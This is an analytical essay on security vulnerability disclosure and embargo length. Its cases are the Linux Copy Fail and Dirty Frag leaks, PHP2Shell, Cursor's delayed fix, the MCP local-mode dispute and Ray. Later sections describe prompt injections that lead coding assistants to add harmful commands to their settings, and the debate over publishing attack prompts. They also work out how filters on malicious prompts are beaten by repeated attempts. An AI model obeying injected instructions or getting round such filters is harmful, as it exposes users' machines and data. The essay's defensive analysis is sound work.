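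Other people on the list were seeing duplicate reports. Clemens Lang wrote that separate groups using language models were reporting the same issues before embargoes ended. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the Linux kernel, saw duplicates within the few days it takes to merge a fix, according to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*. Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs were reported more than once.

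A third is well above the 2017 figure of 12.7%, but it is one developer's impression of one project, and he gave no earlier figure for comparison. More people searching would raise the share even if no two of them used the same model. The estimate also counts people who report flaws, and attackers may look elsewhere. VulnCheck's early figures show attackers using very few of the flaws that people find with AI.

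Stanley also had practical reasons. His projects allow embargoes of up to 90 days, and he explained that the flood of private reports was causing more accidental leaks. Developers were also pasting embargoed reports into public AI services to get help with fixes. Making reports public as soon as they arrived would let many more people share the work.

Some of his colleagues objected that searching with a language model is slow and expensive. They argued that somebody can find any flaw with enough time and money, so a flaw isn't common knowledge just because an AI found it. Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that became public the day after Stanley's first message, partly supports them. The blog post *CVE-2026-31431* says an AI tool singled it out in about an hour, but only after the finder, Taeyang Lee, had chosen which part of Linux to search and told the tool what to look for. An attacker without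 his idea might have needed far longer. The objection gets weaker as searches get cheaper, though, and it never applied much to well-funded attackers.

Stanley also feared that AI companies would train their models on embargoed reports, and that other users would then learn about the flaws from those models. This risk seems smaller, because his colleagues estimated that new data takes about six months to reach a model, twice as long as his longest embargo.

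The most serious objection concerns users who have no fix yet. Bagnall pointed out that language models also make it easier to build an exploit from a patch or an announcement, which makes it more important for everyone to patch at the same time. The developer Greg Dahlman told the list that AI had made flaws much easier to find but had not made patching easier, and that shorter embargoes would not correct this. Melissa Hathaway, in an article whose abstract appears in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), similarly called for large-scale coordinated patching and investment in automated repair.

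In the end Stanley kept his embargoes but told colleagues to avoid them unless necessary, and Bagnall wrote that Samba was "continuing to muddle along more or less as before".

### Copy Fail and the fix that gave away the next flaw

Copy Fail lets any ordinary user of a Linux machine take full control of it. Lee's report reached the kernel's security team on 23 March 2026, and the developers added a fix to the main version of Linux on 1 April. The security firm Theori published the flaw on 29 April (InfoQ, *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag*, 2026). A working exploit came out the same day, and CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 1 May. VulnCheck has since counted more than 140 valid exploits, many of them derived from earlier ones.

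The researcher Hyunwoo Kim almost immediately found two related flaws, together known as Dirty Frag. He reported them on 29 and 30 April the way Linux developers often do. He privately told the security team what an attacker could achieve, and he posted the patches on an open developers' list, where a security fix can look like a routine repair.

According to Reconix's timeline, Kuan-Ting Chen reported the second flaw nine hours after Kim did and included code to reproduce it. Kim's first patch was already on the open list by then, but Reconix describes Chen's report as independent. Chen also proposed the fix that the maintainers eventually used.

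On 7 May Kim sent the full details to a private list for Linux distributions, the projects and companies that package Linux for users. Everyone agreed that the embargo would last until 12 May unless the details leaked from outside. It ended on 7 May, when a developer who goes by SiCk published an attack he had worked out from the public fix, which another researcher had openly compared to Copy Fail. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, SiCk (2026) said he had had no contact with anyone under the embargo and had not known its date, and he apologised to Kim. He told iTnews that he had not used AI.

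Kim then published everything, with the distributions' agreement. One of the two flaws still had no patch in the kernel, and users of Red Hat, Debian, Ubuntu and other distributions had no fixes to install, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026). They could switch off the affected parts of Linux, but this broke some VPN connections. The flaws also had no CVE numbers yet, so security tools that track flaws by number missed them at first, according to Tok's *Another Universal Linux Local Privilege Escalation (LPE) Vulnerability* (2026).

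It isn't clear how many attacks resulted. By 11 May Microsoft had seen limited activity that might have involved either Dirty Frag or Copy Fail. Without SiCk, the details would have come out the next day, though probably with patches ready.

The case is weaker evidence than people often suggest that attackers will find everything anyway, because only Chen rediscovered the flaw. SiCk learned of it from the fix, which James (2026), a Gentoo developer, thought worth recording because it shows how quickly people now turn fixes into exploits. Chen's report came a day after people had learned from Copy Fail what kind of mistake to look for, so the nine-hour gap is hardly typical. Copy Fail itself had gone unnoticed for about a decade.

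SiCk published on the day the embargo began, so a shorter embargo would not have stopped him. The problem was the week before, when Kim's patches were public but he had not yet contacted the distributions. If Kim had told them on 30 April, they would have had a week to prepare.

Working fast also had a downside, because the repair of 5 May accidentally opened another flaw, Fragnesia. Schaumann (2026) quoted a message in which Kim said Fragnesia had been exposed for about nine days.

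### PHP2Shell

Another embargo leaked in October 2026, this one covering two critical flaws in PHP, the language behind a large share of the world's websites. *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that researchers had found the flaws while auditing PHP with OpenAI and Google models. Together known as PHP2Shell, they let an outsider run code on a server without logging in.

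PHP's developers released emergency patches on 21 October, but news of the flaws had already leaked. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). The vulnerability tracker OffSeq dates the first exploitation attempts to shortly before the patches. Those attackers may have heard about the leak or found the flaws with similar models, and the timing fits both explanations.

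Five days after the patches, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). So the leak did not cause the immediate wave of break-ins that many had feared. However, OffSeq lists confirmed attacks on real systems, including Palo Alto Networks devices, and warns that millions of servers remain vulnerable.

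Linux and PHP are not AI products, but they share a risk with self-hosted AI products such as Langflow and LiteLLM. All are open-source software that users have to patch, and attackers can read the patches, so a quiet fix posted in public can reveal the flaw. The vendor of a hosted chatbot makes its repairs out of sight, so nobody can do to it what SiCk did to Kim. Attackers could still find a flaw independently, perhaps more easily, since anyone with an account can try out attacks in plain English. But none of the rediscovery estimates covers prompt injections or jailbreaks, so applying 12.7% or a third to them would be a guess.

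### How long should an embargo last?

If rediscovery has become faster, long embargoes are riskier than they used to be, and this is the main argument for shortening them.

In the older data, more than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came in the first month, so cutting an embargo from 90 days to 30 would have avoided fewer than 40% of them. Part of the decline after the first month may only reflect that vendors had fixed the flaws by then. To avoid most rediscoveries, an embargo would have to last days or perhaps a couple of weeks, and many vendors can't write and test a fix that quickly.

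The right embargo length also depends on how the fix reaches users. Bagnall observed that some engineers at his company seem to spend all their time planning upgrades of one complex system, while other programs on their workstations update automatically. He doubted that all projects should follow the same process. The vendor of a hosted AI product needs time only to make the repair, so a short embargo should do users little harm if the flaw can be fixed at all. Users' slowness to update can't explain Microsoft's eight months on CoSnitch. For a self-hosted product, early disclosure helps users only if they have a patch or a workable precaution.

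Vendors and finders don't have to settle in advance how long to keep a flaw secret. A second report of the same flaw is good evidence that secrecy is failing, so they could agree to publish sooner if one arrives, much as the Linux distributions had agreed to do after a leak. But the second report usually goes to the vendor, and the first finder will hear of it only if the vendor passes it on.

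## Does going public make vendors fix flaws sooner?

An agreement to publish early if a second report arrives works only with a vendor that replies to the finder. Finders who publish an unfixed flaw often say the vendor stopped replying and they saw no other way to get it fixed. They assume that publicity makes vendors act when they would otherwise wait.

### Who pays for a delay

A vendor that puts off a fix saves engineers' time and avoids the risk of breaking something in a hurry. If attackers use the flaw in the meantime, most of the loss falls on users, who may never learn how the attacker got in. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, built a model of this problem. In simplified form, the vendor releases the fix on the day t that minimises

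C(t) + λL(t)

C(t) is the cost of producing the fix, which falls if the engineers have more time. L(t) is what users lose to attacks before the fix arrives, and λ is the share of that loss the vendor bears. Society bears the whole loss, which corresponds to λ = 1. The vendor's λ is usually well below 1, so the vendor releases the fix later than would be best for society.

Publication raises λ because customers learn about the flaw and which vendor is responsible. Some may leave, and any who sue can show how long the vendor had known. Publication also makes L rise faster, because attackers learn about the flaw too. Both effects give the vendor reason to fix the flaw sooner, but the faster rise in L does so by putting users in more danger. A credible threat to publish avoids that added danger if the vendor fixes the flaw before publication.

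In *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (2007), Telang and Wattal used stock prices to estimate how much the announcement of a flaw costs the vendor. They collected reports of flaws from newspapers and industry sources such as CERT/CC, then compared each vendor's share price after the news with the price expected from general market movements. On average, the vendor lost about 0.6% of its market value. Small vendors, vendors in competitive markets and vendors with no patch ready when the news came out lost more.

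That last result gives a vendor a reason to fix a flaw before it is published. Still, the 0.6% loss is less than many shares move on an ordinary day, and a study of short-term price changes can't show whether it lasted. Newspapers ignore most flaws, so the typical published flaw probably costs its vendor less.

### Patch times after disclosure

The best-known direct evidence is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010), which used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus. It estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day for a flaw that still lacked one. For example, raising a constant daily chance from 1% to 2.5% would cut the average time to a patch from 100 days to 40. Vendors also patched severe flaws sooner than minor ones.

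Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed the group's data from 2001 to 2003 and concluded that patches for private flaws took about 35% longer than patches for public ones, after adjusting for severity and other differences. A revised model put the figure at 63%. Before these adjustments, public flaws stayed unpatched for longer than private ones. The reanalysis suggested that this was because finders tend to keep the most dangerous flaws private and vendors fix dangerous flaws first.

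The reanalysis's author seems to have read the result backwards. In the kind of model used, a positive coefficient means that patches arrive sooner, and the average coefficient for private disclosure was positive. For a flaw of average severity, the printed figures imply that vendors patched privately disclosed flaws faster than public ones in 2001 but slower in 2003. Unless the author mislabelled a variable, the reanalysis does not independently support the original finding. Its models also fitted the data poorly, so it isn't strong evidence against the finding either.

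In the original study, finders chose which flaws to publish, and statistical adjustment may not have removed all the differences between those flaws and the rest. The data are also more than twenty years old and come from conventional software.

Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, studied flaws that several vendors shared and found that competition also affected patch times. Vendors that shared a flaw influenced one another even if they were in unrelated markets. One likely reason is that the first vendor's patch acts as public disclosure of the flaw in the other vendors' products.

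### Project Zero's deadlines

Project Zero, the Google team behind the 90-day limit, looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. It began in 2014, and since 2015 it has allowed up to 14 more days when a fix is nearly ready. By the team's own count, vendors fixed 95.8% of the flaws in time during its first five years.

Ryan Schoen's *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022) covers 376 flaws that Project Zero reported between 2019 and 2021. Vendors had fixed 351 of them. They took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw in 2021, compared with about 80 days three years earlier.

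These figures have no comparison group, so they can't show how quickly the same vendors would have fixed the same flaws without a deadline. Vendors might well prioritize Project Zero's reports anyway, because they are detailed and come from Google. However, Microsoft averaged 83 days, just inside the 90-day limit, while the Linux kernel's developers averaged 25. Microsoft's monthly patch schedule explains some of the gap, but an average so close to the limit suggests that the deadline influenced when Microsoft finished.

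Almost all the fixes came before publication, so a study comparing published flaws with unpublished ones would miss most of the effect of a deadline. A vendor that fixed a flaw on day 85 to avoid bad press would appear in the data as one that fixed it without pressure from publicity.

*Policy and Disclosure: 2025 Edition*, by Tim Willis, describes a trial that Project Zero began in July 2025. About a week after reporting a flaw, the team publicly names the vendor and the product and gives the date of the report and the date the deadline expires. It still withholds the technical details. The main aim is to alert companies that build on another vendor's code, because they are often slow to pick up a fix once it exists.

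The change lets outsiders track, from the first week, how long the original vendor is taking to fix a flaw. This probably puts only mild pressure on the vendor, since customers can't tell from such a notice whether the flaw is trivial or grave. But attackers also learn very little from it, especially about a product they would be searching for flaws anyway.

### Seven months at Cursor

Cursor, a code editor built around an AI assistant, runs on the developer's own computer, so users have to install its fixes. On Windows, opening a project folder in a vulnerable version could automatically run a malicious program that an attacker had put there. Developers often download strangers' projects, so an attacker would only have needed to get one developer to open a project containing such a program. This was an ordinary software bug that did not involve the AI model.

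The security firm Mindgard, which sells testing and protection for AI systems, reported the flaw to Cursor on 15 December 2025. According to Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*, the firm wrote to Cursor's published address for security reports, sent follow-ups and finally asked publicly for a contact. Cursor promises on its security page to acknowledge reports within five business days, but The Hacker News (2026) found that the first substantive reply took a month. Cursor's head of security then explained that an automatic process had failed to invite Mindgard to the company's private bug bounty on HackerOne.

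Mindgard submitted the report again, and it was closed the next day as "informative" and out of scope. After Mindgard objected, HackerOne reopened the report, reproduced the flaw and confirmed on 20 January that Cursor had the details. Mindgard asked for updates in February, March and April and heard nothing. On 14 July it published the details, with no known fix available. It advised companies to block programs from running inside project folders, and everyone else to open unfamiliar projects only on an isolated virtual machine.

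Most of this timeline comes from Mindgard. Cursor posted *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* on its forum the next day. In it, the company admitted that it had not replied to the researcher in good time, and it did not dispute any of the dates.

Mindgard was less careful in counting the versions Cursor had released in the meantime, giving "197+" in one part of its article and "more than 70" in another without explaining the difference. Either way, Cursor had plenty of opportunities to ship a fix. Mindgard also hadn't checked most of those versions. It told The Hacker News that it last tested on 30 April, with version 3.2.16. Cursor had reached 3.11 by publication day, so Mindgard published without knowing whether the flaw was still there.

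### When did the fix arrive?

Cursor's statement of 15 July gave no sign of a fix. Cursor said the flaw fell outside the bounty programme because customers are responsible for the projects they open, and it recommended Workspace Trust, a setting that opens unfamiliar folders in a restricted mode. Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* replied that Cursor leaves this setting off by default and that the restricted mode disables the AI features people use Cursor for.

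Other statements from Cursor are hard to reconcile with this one. According to It's FOSS's *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users*, a spokesperson told the security site Dark Reading that "we are addressing this". Press reports also quoted the company as saying it had addressed the flaw on 13 July, the day before Mindgard published. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability*, wrote on 28 July that Cursor had silently released a patch shortly before the disclosure.

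In August Cursor said in an update to its forum post that the editor no longer looked for the program in the project folder, and it advised users to install version 3.13.25 or later.

The date of 13 July is doubtful, because a company that had just fixed a flaw would normally say so when defending itself two days later. An engineer may have finished the repair on the 13th and users may have received it later, which would make both statements roughly true. If Cursor knew the article was coming, the prospect of publication could have prompted the fix a day early. Cursor may also have already been working on the problem for its own reasons. The documented facts are that the flaw was still there on 30 April, more than three months after Cursor had the details, and that Cursor confirmed a fix within about seven weeks of publication.

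Other effects of publication are easier to trace. Cursor made its first public statement about the flaw the day after publication. VulnCheck, not Cursor, assigned the flaw a CVE number on 17 July. VulnCheck's *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026) includes a CISA assessment from the same day, which listed a proof of concept but no active exploitation.

A customer posting on Cursor's forum as NIEREIN described the commercial pressure. In *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry for the git.exe (CWE-426)*, NIEREIN wrote that their company's security team had paused its use of Cursor because press coverage made the flaw sound unresolved. They wanted to keep the product, and their own tests suggested the flaw was gone, but security reviewers wouldn't accept news articles in place of a statement from the vendor. Cursor's staff eventually replied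 that they had updated the announcement to make clear the flaw was fixed.

This is only one customer, but the account fits the theory well. Cursor had lost nothing by ignoring Mindgard's private messages, but after publication, ignoring the problem led a paying company to pause its use of the product. Cursor could have ended that pause sooner by naming the fixed version in July.

### Would Cursor have fixed it anyway?

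Cursor has often fixed flaws quickly after a private report. In September 2024 it blocked a prompt injection on its servers within two hours, according to GCVE's *RCE via Prompt Injection Into Cursor's Terminal Cmd-K*. In December 2025, the month of Mindgard's first report, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the security firm Cyata had worked with Cursor to quickly patch a different flaw. On 13 February 2026, while Mindgard was waiting, Cursor published an advisory for another Git-related flaw that the firm Novee had reported privately.

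Publicity may still have mattered in these cases, because security firms usually publish what they find once a fix is out. A vendor that receives a report from one of them can expect an article, and would prefer it to say that the vendor acted fast. That expectation did not help in Mindgard's case, although Mindgard was also a security firm. A fixed publication date might have helped. Under Project Zero's rule, the details would have come out on 15 March, four months earlier than they did.

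The main difference between Mindgard's report and the others is that it went missing inside the company and then someone ruled it out of scope. That looks more like a faulty process than a decision to save money, and such faults are common. Besides the confusion over where to send a report, Longpre and colleagues found that most forms for reporting AI flaws lack questions about details developers need to fix the flaw, such as the model version and the product through which the finder used it.

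Publicity can bring a misdirected report to a vendor's attention, because executives and customers read the news. But a working reply system would fix that problem with much less risk to users, and publicity doesn't help if the report lacks the necessary details.

The case for publicity is stronger when a vendor has received a report but disputes that it needs to act. The security firm Cymulate found the same general weakness in several AI coding tools and published its findings on 4 June 2026. According to The Hacker News, GitHub paid a bounty for the report on its tool but later downgraded the flaw to low severity, Google accepted that its flaw was real, and OpenAI and Cursor closed their reports without accepting them. Private reporting had not led any of the four to release a fix by the time Cymulate published. About two months later, Cursor changed the behaviour in its editor after a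 much more prominent disclosure by Mindgard, though it still maintained that the report was out of scope.

The Cursor cases suggest that publication makes little difference when the vendor accepts a report and someone competent is handling it, but matters more when the vendor has lost or rejected the report. Finders mostly publish unfixed flaws in the latter situations, so publicity would probably speed up the average fix less than the cases in the news suggest.

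### Recall and Muse

Microsoft's Recall drew a faster and larger response. Recall is a Windows feature that takes frequent screenshots and uses AI to make them searchable. Microsoft announced it on 20 May 2024 and planned to ship it on new computers from 18 June. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont examined an early version and reported that other software running under the user's account could read the stored text. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, released a tool that demonstrated this.

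On 7 June Microsoft announced that Recall would be off by default, and that it would add encryption and require users to prove their identity. Six days later it postponed the general launch. In September it described a rebuilt version that kept the data in an isolated part of the computer. The feature did not reach most eligible users until April 2025.

Microsoft was also under general pressure to improve its security, which could also help explain why it redesigned Recall. In April 2024 a US government review board severely criticised the company's security culture, and in early May its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to put security ahead of new features. Microsoft's president was testifying to Congress about its security failures on the day the company postponed Recall. But Microsoft announced the original design after both the review and Nadella's message, then redesigned it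 within weeks of specific public criticism. That sequence is fairly good evidence that the criticism mattered.

The circumstances were also unusually favourable to publication. Recall had not shipped, so attackers had almost no one to target, and Microsoft could change the design without asking users to install anything. Microsoft also had a launch to protect, which gave researchers leverage that few people who find flaws in existing products have.

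Vendors may not respond to publicity about an existing product, at least at first. On 22 September 2026, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue* that Meta's AI agent Muse had an unpatched flaw. Meta knew about the flaw but had not commented. The article appeared too early to show whether the coverage worked, and Cursor's case would have looked much the same on 14 July. The article does show that knowing about the flaw had not led Meta to release a patch before the press covered it.

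### Does the pressure last?

A vendor can respond to bad publicity by fixing only the publicized flaw or by changing how it builds and maintains its product. Cursor's conduct after July 2026 provides some evidence of which it did.

On 20 July, six days after Mindgard's article, the firm Manifold Security told Cursor about another way a downloaded project could run commands before the user agreed to trust it. Cursor released a fix in three days. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust*, Cursor then closed the report as informative and published no advisory. Manifold found that the fix was only partial, because the commands still ran outside the sandbox.

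Fixing a flaw in three days is far better than taking seven months, and the recent bad press may have helped, although Cursor had been this fast before. Cursor was hardly more open, though. It made this fix silently while customers were complaining about the same silence in the Mindgard case. In August, Cursor's staff accepted the complaint and promised to work on how they communicate such issues.

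Cursor had also fixed a similar flaw in 2025, which let a file in a downloaded project start an attacker's program. That flaw received a CVE and a severity score of 8.8. Publicity got it fixed, but according to Manifold, Cursor shipped the new feature with the same weakness five months later.

Other vendors have had similar trouble. On 1 September 2026 Manifold published eight related flaws in seven AI coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Four were still unpatched at the time, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026). VS Code, the editor Cursor is based on, had blocked this kind of attack in 2021. *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026) reports that the firm Sonar found this kind of flaw in Claude Code in April 2026, and that it returned in June after Anthropic had fixed it. A second route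 for the attack was still open in September.

Five of Manifold's eight reports came back as duplicates. If each report covered one of the eight flaws, the vendor must already have known about at least one of the four that remained unpatched. So vendors had received private warnings, and in some cases had years of public precedent from other products, but had not permanently removed the weakness.

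Lasting improvement probably needs measures that a single article can't provide, such as automatic tests that stop an old flaw from coming back. Of these cases, Recall is the best example of a deeper change, and Microsoft made that change before release, when redesign was easiest. None of the cases shows how much a vendor spent on security before and after the publicity, so we can't tell from them whether publicity leads to lasting investment.

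Disclosure also puts little pressure on a vendor if few people hear about it. paddo noted that a post about Manifold's findings received three points and one comment on the discussion site Hacker News. The post appeared on the same day as major announcements from Anthropic and OpenAI. With published flaws increasing as fast as VulnCheck's figures indicate, most will get about that much attention. A vendor can then expect to lose few customers by waiting to fix a flaw, while attackers who monitor the advisory databases will still find the details.

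## What if the flaw is intended behaviour or cannot be fully fixed?

Some vendors never fix a reported flaw because they regard the behaviour as part of the product. Some weaknesses have no complete fix because they come from the way language models process text. In either case, an embargo has no obvious end date, and users who later read about the flaw have no patch to install.

### The dispute over the Model Context Protocol

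Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI systems to use outside tools, such as a database or a company's files. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, Google DeepMind followed, and Anthropic donated it to the Linux Foundation that December, according to *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*. The AI system reaches each tool through a small program called a server. In local mode, which developers call STDIO, the AI product starts the server on its own machine by running a command from its settings.

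The security firm OX Security found that local mode runs whatever command the settings contain. If the command starts something other than an MCP server, the product reports an error, but only after the command has run. In *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, the firm called this a critical flaw at the core of the protocol, present in Anthropic's official code libraries for every supported programming language.

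OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, Anthropic replied that the reported behaviour was "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and a secure default. Anthropic later changed its security guidance to recommend caution with local mode, but did not change the code. OX then told Anthropic that it intended to publish and, by OX's account, Anthropic did not object. OX published the findings in April.

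Anthropic's position is easy to defend if the person who writes the settings also owns the computer. Local mode exists to start programs, and someone who can edit the settings on their own laptop can already run any program there. The Model Context Protocol project takes the same position in its security policy. A malicious server can run code as soon as someone starts it, so the libraries don't try to protect the client and server from each other, and the project warns developers that local mode "is not a sandbox". LangChain, whose software builds on Anthropic's code, told OX that application developers have to check untrusted input themselves. BD TechTalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes another argument, that a universal standard should put few limits on what developers can build.

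But OX found many products in which someone else can write the settings. Some have a web page for adding tools, and on some servers that page was open to anyone on the internet. Coding assistants can edit their own settings files, so a prompt injection may get them to add a harmful command. OX reported that this needed no user approval in the code editor Windsurf. Cursor, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI require at least one confirmation, so by their vendors' standards this is not a vulnerability. OX objected that users may approve a change without knowing what it does.

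OX argued that when so many developers make the same mistake, a safer default in the shared code would do more good than telling each of them to be careful. Its best example is Flowise, a tool for building AI agents, whose developers had done what Anthropic expects and allowed only certain programs to run. OX got past the restriction because one of the permitted programs could start other programs.

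That example also counts against OX's proposal that Anthropic add a list of permitted commands to its libraries, because Flowise already had such a list. OX also proposed a setting, clearly marked as dangerous, that developers would have to switch on before their product could run arbitrary commands. This wouldn't stop a careless developer, but it would make the risk hard to overlook. OX's claim that a fix at the root would have "instantly protected millions of downstream users" is too optimistic. Developers would first have had to adopt the new library, and users of self-hosted products would then have had to install an update.

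Local mode works as intended, as Anthropic says, but OX is right that the design makes a serious mistake easy. The warning setting seems a reasonable compromise, because it would still have let developers start any program.

### Fixes in the products that use it

OX reported the problem separately to the makers of dependent products, which led to some fixes. Of the ten CVEs in its April list, OX marked three as patched, including the one in LiteLLM. For a fourth, Upsonic, which makes software for building agents, added a warning. OX marked the other six only as reported.

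OX Security ran commands on the live servers of Letta and DocsGPT. Both vendors repaired those servers, but OX's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* still listed their self-hosted versions as vulnerable. The advisory also listed every version of Langflow as vulnerable. OX reported the flaw to Langflow's maintainers on 11 January and received no direct acknowledgement until 18 March, according to its technical companion to *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*.

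OX was inconsistent about protecting users who had no fix. It withheld the names of three vulnerable products, presumably to give their vendors more time, yet it named others that had no patch and explained how to attack them.

### 7,374 servers or 200,000?

OX confirmed 7,374 vulnerable servers through Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet. It estimated that there were "up to" 200,000 vulnerable installations, 27 times as many. Flyingpenguin reported the estimate as "more than 200,000". The headline *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* presented the figure without any uncertainty, although the article explained that OX had extrapolated it.

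Some gap is likely because Shodan can't detect machines behind a company's firewall. But outsiders can't easily reach those machines either, so they shouldn't count as equally exposed. The smaller number may also overstate the exposure. The same article describes these servers as having local mode active on a public address, which doesn't establish that a stranger could change the settings on each one. OX says it ran commands on six live platforms.

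Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* examined the code of more than 19,000 MCP servers and estimated that 600 to 1,650 of them (3.1% to 8.6%) contained exploitable flaws. This doesn't confirm or refute OX's total, because Trend Micro counted code repositories, not running servers, and included other kinds of flaw. Whether outsiders can reach a particular server's settings matters more to the person responsible for it than any of these totals.

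### Ray, where attackers did come

In 2023, Anyscale had made much the same argument as Anthropic. Its framework, Ray, spreads AI work across many machines. Late that year, researchers reported five flaws in Ray, and Anyscale fixed four. The fifth was that Ray's job interface had no login, so anyone who could reach it over a network could run code on the machines.

Anyscale replied in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that Ray is meant to run people's code. Users had to keep it away from untrusted networks, and anyone on the trusted network was supposed to have full control. Anyscale had not added a login because it feared that users would rely on it and neglect to secure the network. But it accepted that reasonable people could disagree, and promised to add one in a future release.

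The flaw's CVE record was labelled "disputed". In *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* (March 2024), the security firm Oligo Security explained that many scanning tools ignore disputed flaws and that Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities didn't include this one. Companies that relied on those tools got no warning, while attackers could read the public record. Oligo found that attackers had broken into thousands of Ray servers. They used the machines to mine cryptocurrency, and many of the servers held passwords and access keys. Anyscale told TechTarget that it had received no reports of exploitation. It soon released a free tool that checks whether a Ray installation is open to the internet, described in its *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*.

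It is unclear whether publication caused the attacks. Oligo wrote that they may have begun in September 2023, before anyone disclosed the flaw, but its evidence for that date is thin. The first mining program it noticed was installed on 21 February 2024, about three months after disclosure. The September date comes from an internet address linked to that program. The address had been accepting connections since then, but perhaps for some other purpose. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay*, a public record of the campaign, also gives September 2023, but it cites Oligo's research, so it isn't independent confirmation.

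Public warnings and Anyscale's checking tool were not enough to get users to close off their servers. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) described a second wave of attacks and reported more than 200,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand in early 2024, though some of these were honeypots and Ray had presumably become more popular too.

Three days after that report, Anyscale announced a built-in login for Ray (Saglam, 2025, *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*), which it had promised two years earlier. The report didn't prompt the work, because engineers can't have built a feature that touches every part of Ray in three days, but it may have affected the date of the announcement. At first, users had to switch the login on themselves. According to Ray's documentation, it is on by default for single-machine clusters from version 2.59 and for all clusters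 from version 2.61. The official US record, NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, still carries the "disputed" label.

Anyscale was right that a properly isolated Ray cluster was safe, but many users did not isolate theirs, and the company eventually changed the default. This supports OX's side of the MCP dispute better than anything in OX's own report. The cases differ, though, because anyone who could reach an exposed Ray server could attack it directly, whereas an attack through MCP also needs a product that lets outsiders influence its settings. OX demonstrated such attacks but reported none by criminals.

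### One technique, many products

After OX finished its research on the MCP problem, it learned that others had already reported the same underlying weakness in five products in 2025 and 2026, including Cursor and the chat program LibreChat. Each report described it as a flaw in one product. OX looked for the pattern across products and made more than 30 reports. An attacker who read any of the five earlier reports could have done the same search.

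A report about a flaw in one AI product can put users of other products at risk before the vendors of those products know about it. Varonis's questioning of Copilot and the downloaded-project attacks on coding assistants raise the same concern. MCP's maintainers partly address this. When someone reports a flaw in one official library, they check whether the libraries for other languages share it and try to release the fixes together. But this doesn't extend to the hundreds of products built on those libraries. OX had to contact the makers of those products individually, and an embargo that included them all would probably have leaked.

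A finder in this position can warn developers about the common mistake without listing the products that make it. Attackers still learn what to look for, but they have to find the targets themselves. OX did something similar for the three products it did not name.

Prompt injection attacks carry over to other products even more easily, because they don't depend on one company's code. An email that misleads one assistant may mislead another with little or no change.

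### Should anyone publish attack prompts?

On 24 November 2025 the security researcher Disesdi Susanna Cox published *AI Red Teaming Has An OPSEC Problem*, which objected to AI red teams posting libraries of working attack prompts online. Red teams are people hired to attack a system to find its weaknesses, and OPSEC (operational security) means keeping useful information from an adversary. Daniel Miessler (2025), who also works in AI security, replied the same day in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*, quoting her argument at length.

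Cox's main premise is that vendors can't patch these attacks. Blocking one prompt, or even 50,000, leaves a practically endless supply of variations. Publishing a prompt therefore doesn't help defenders, while an attacker can alter it until something works. She concludes that a red team that publishes a collection of its test prompts endangers every client it has ever had.

Miessler accepted that no complete fix exists but argued that publication is still useful. Defenders who know how attacks work can reduce the risk, and he considered a reduction of 50% to 90% well worth having. He thought attackers gain little from publication, because any serious attacker could already build a system that generates and varies attack prompts, and AI was making this easier. He also said the testers he knows may describe a technique in public but never release the exact prompts that worked on a customer.

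He compared Cox's position to old objections to Metasploit, a widely used collection of exploits, and argued that sharing such tools had helped defenders more than attackers. He supported this with a study he had delegated to his own AI system, in which more than 64 AI agents argued the two sides. He admitted that the results were mixed, and a debate between AI agents doesn't measure how many attacks took place.

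### Is it true that nothing can be patched?

Cox is right about filters that try to recognise malicious text, and Miessler's percentages are less reassuring than they sound. Suppose a filter stops a share d of attempts, and an attacker makes n attempts that each succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − dⁿ

If a filter stops 90% of attempts, an attacker who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of getting through at least once. If it stops 50%, three attempts give nearly the same chance. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real ones aren't. Attackers who learn from their failures will do better, and those who keep repeating a trick the filter already detects will do worse. Either way, a filter mainly protects against people who can't try often or who risk being noticed when they do.

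Her argument is much weaker against limits on what the AI system can do. If an assistant has no way to send data to an outside address, rewording the prompt won't create one. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode works on this principle. Check Point found a way around it, but through a mistake in conventional code, which OpenAI could correct. Attackers can still mislead a model whose access is limited like this, but the vendor can close many of the remaining holes.

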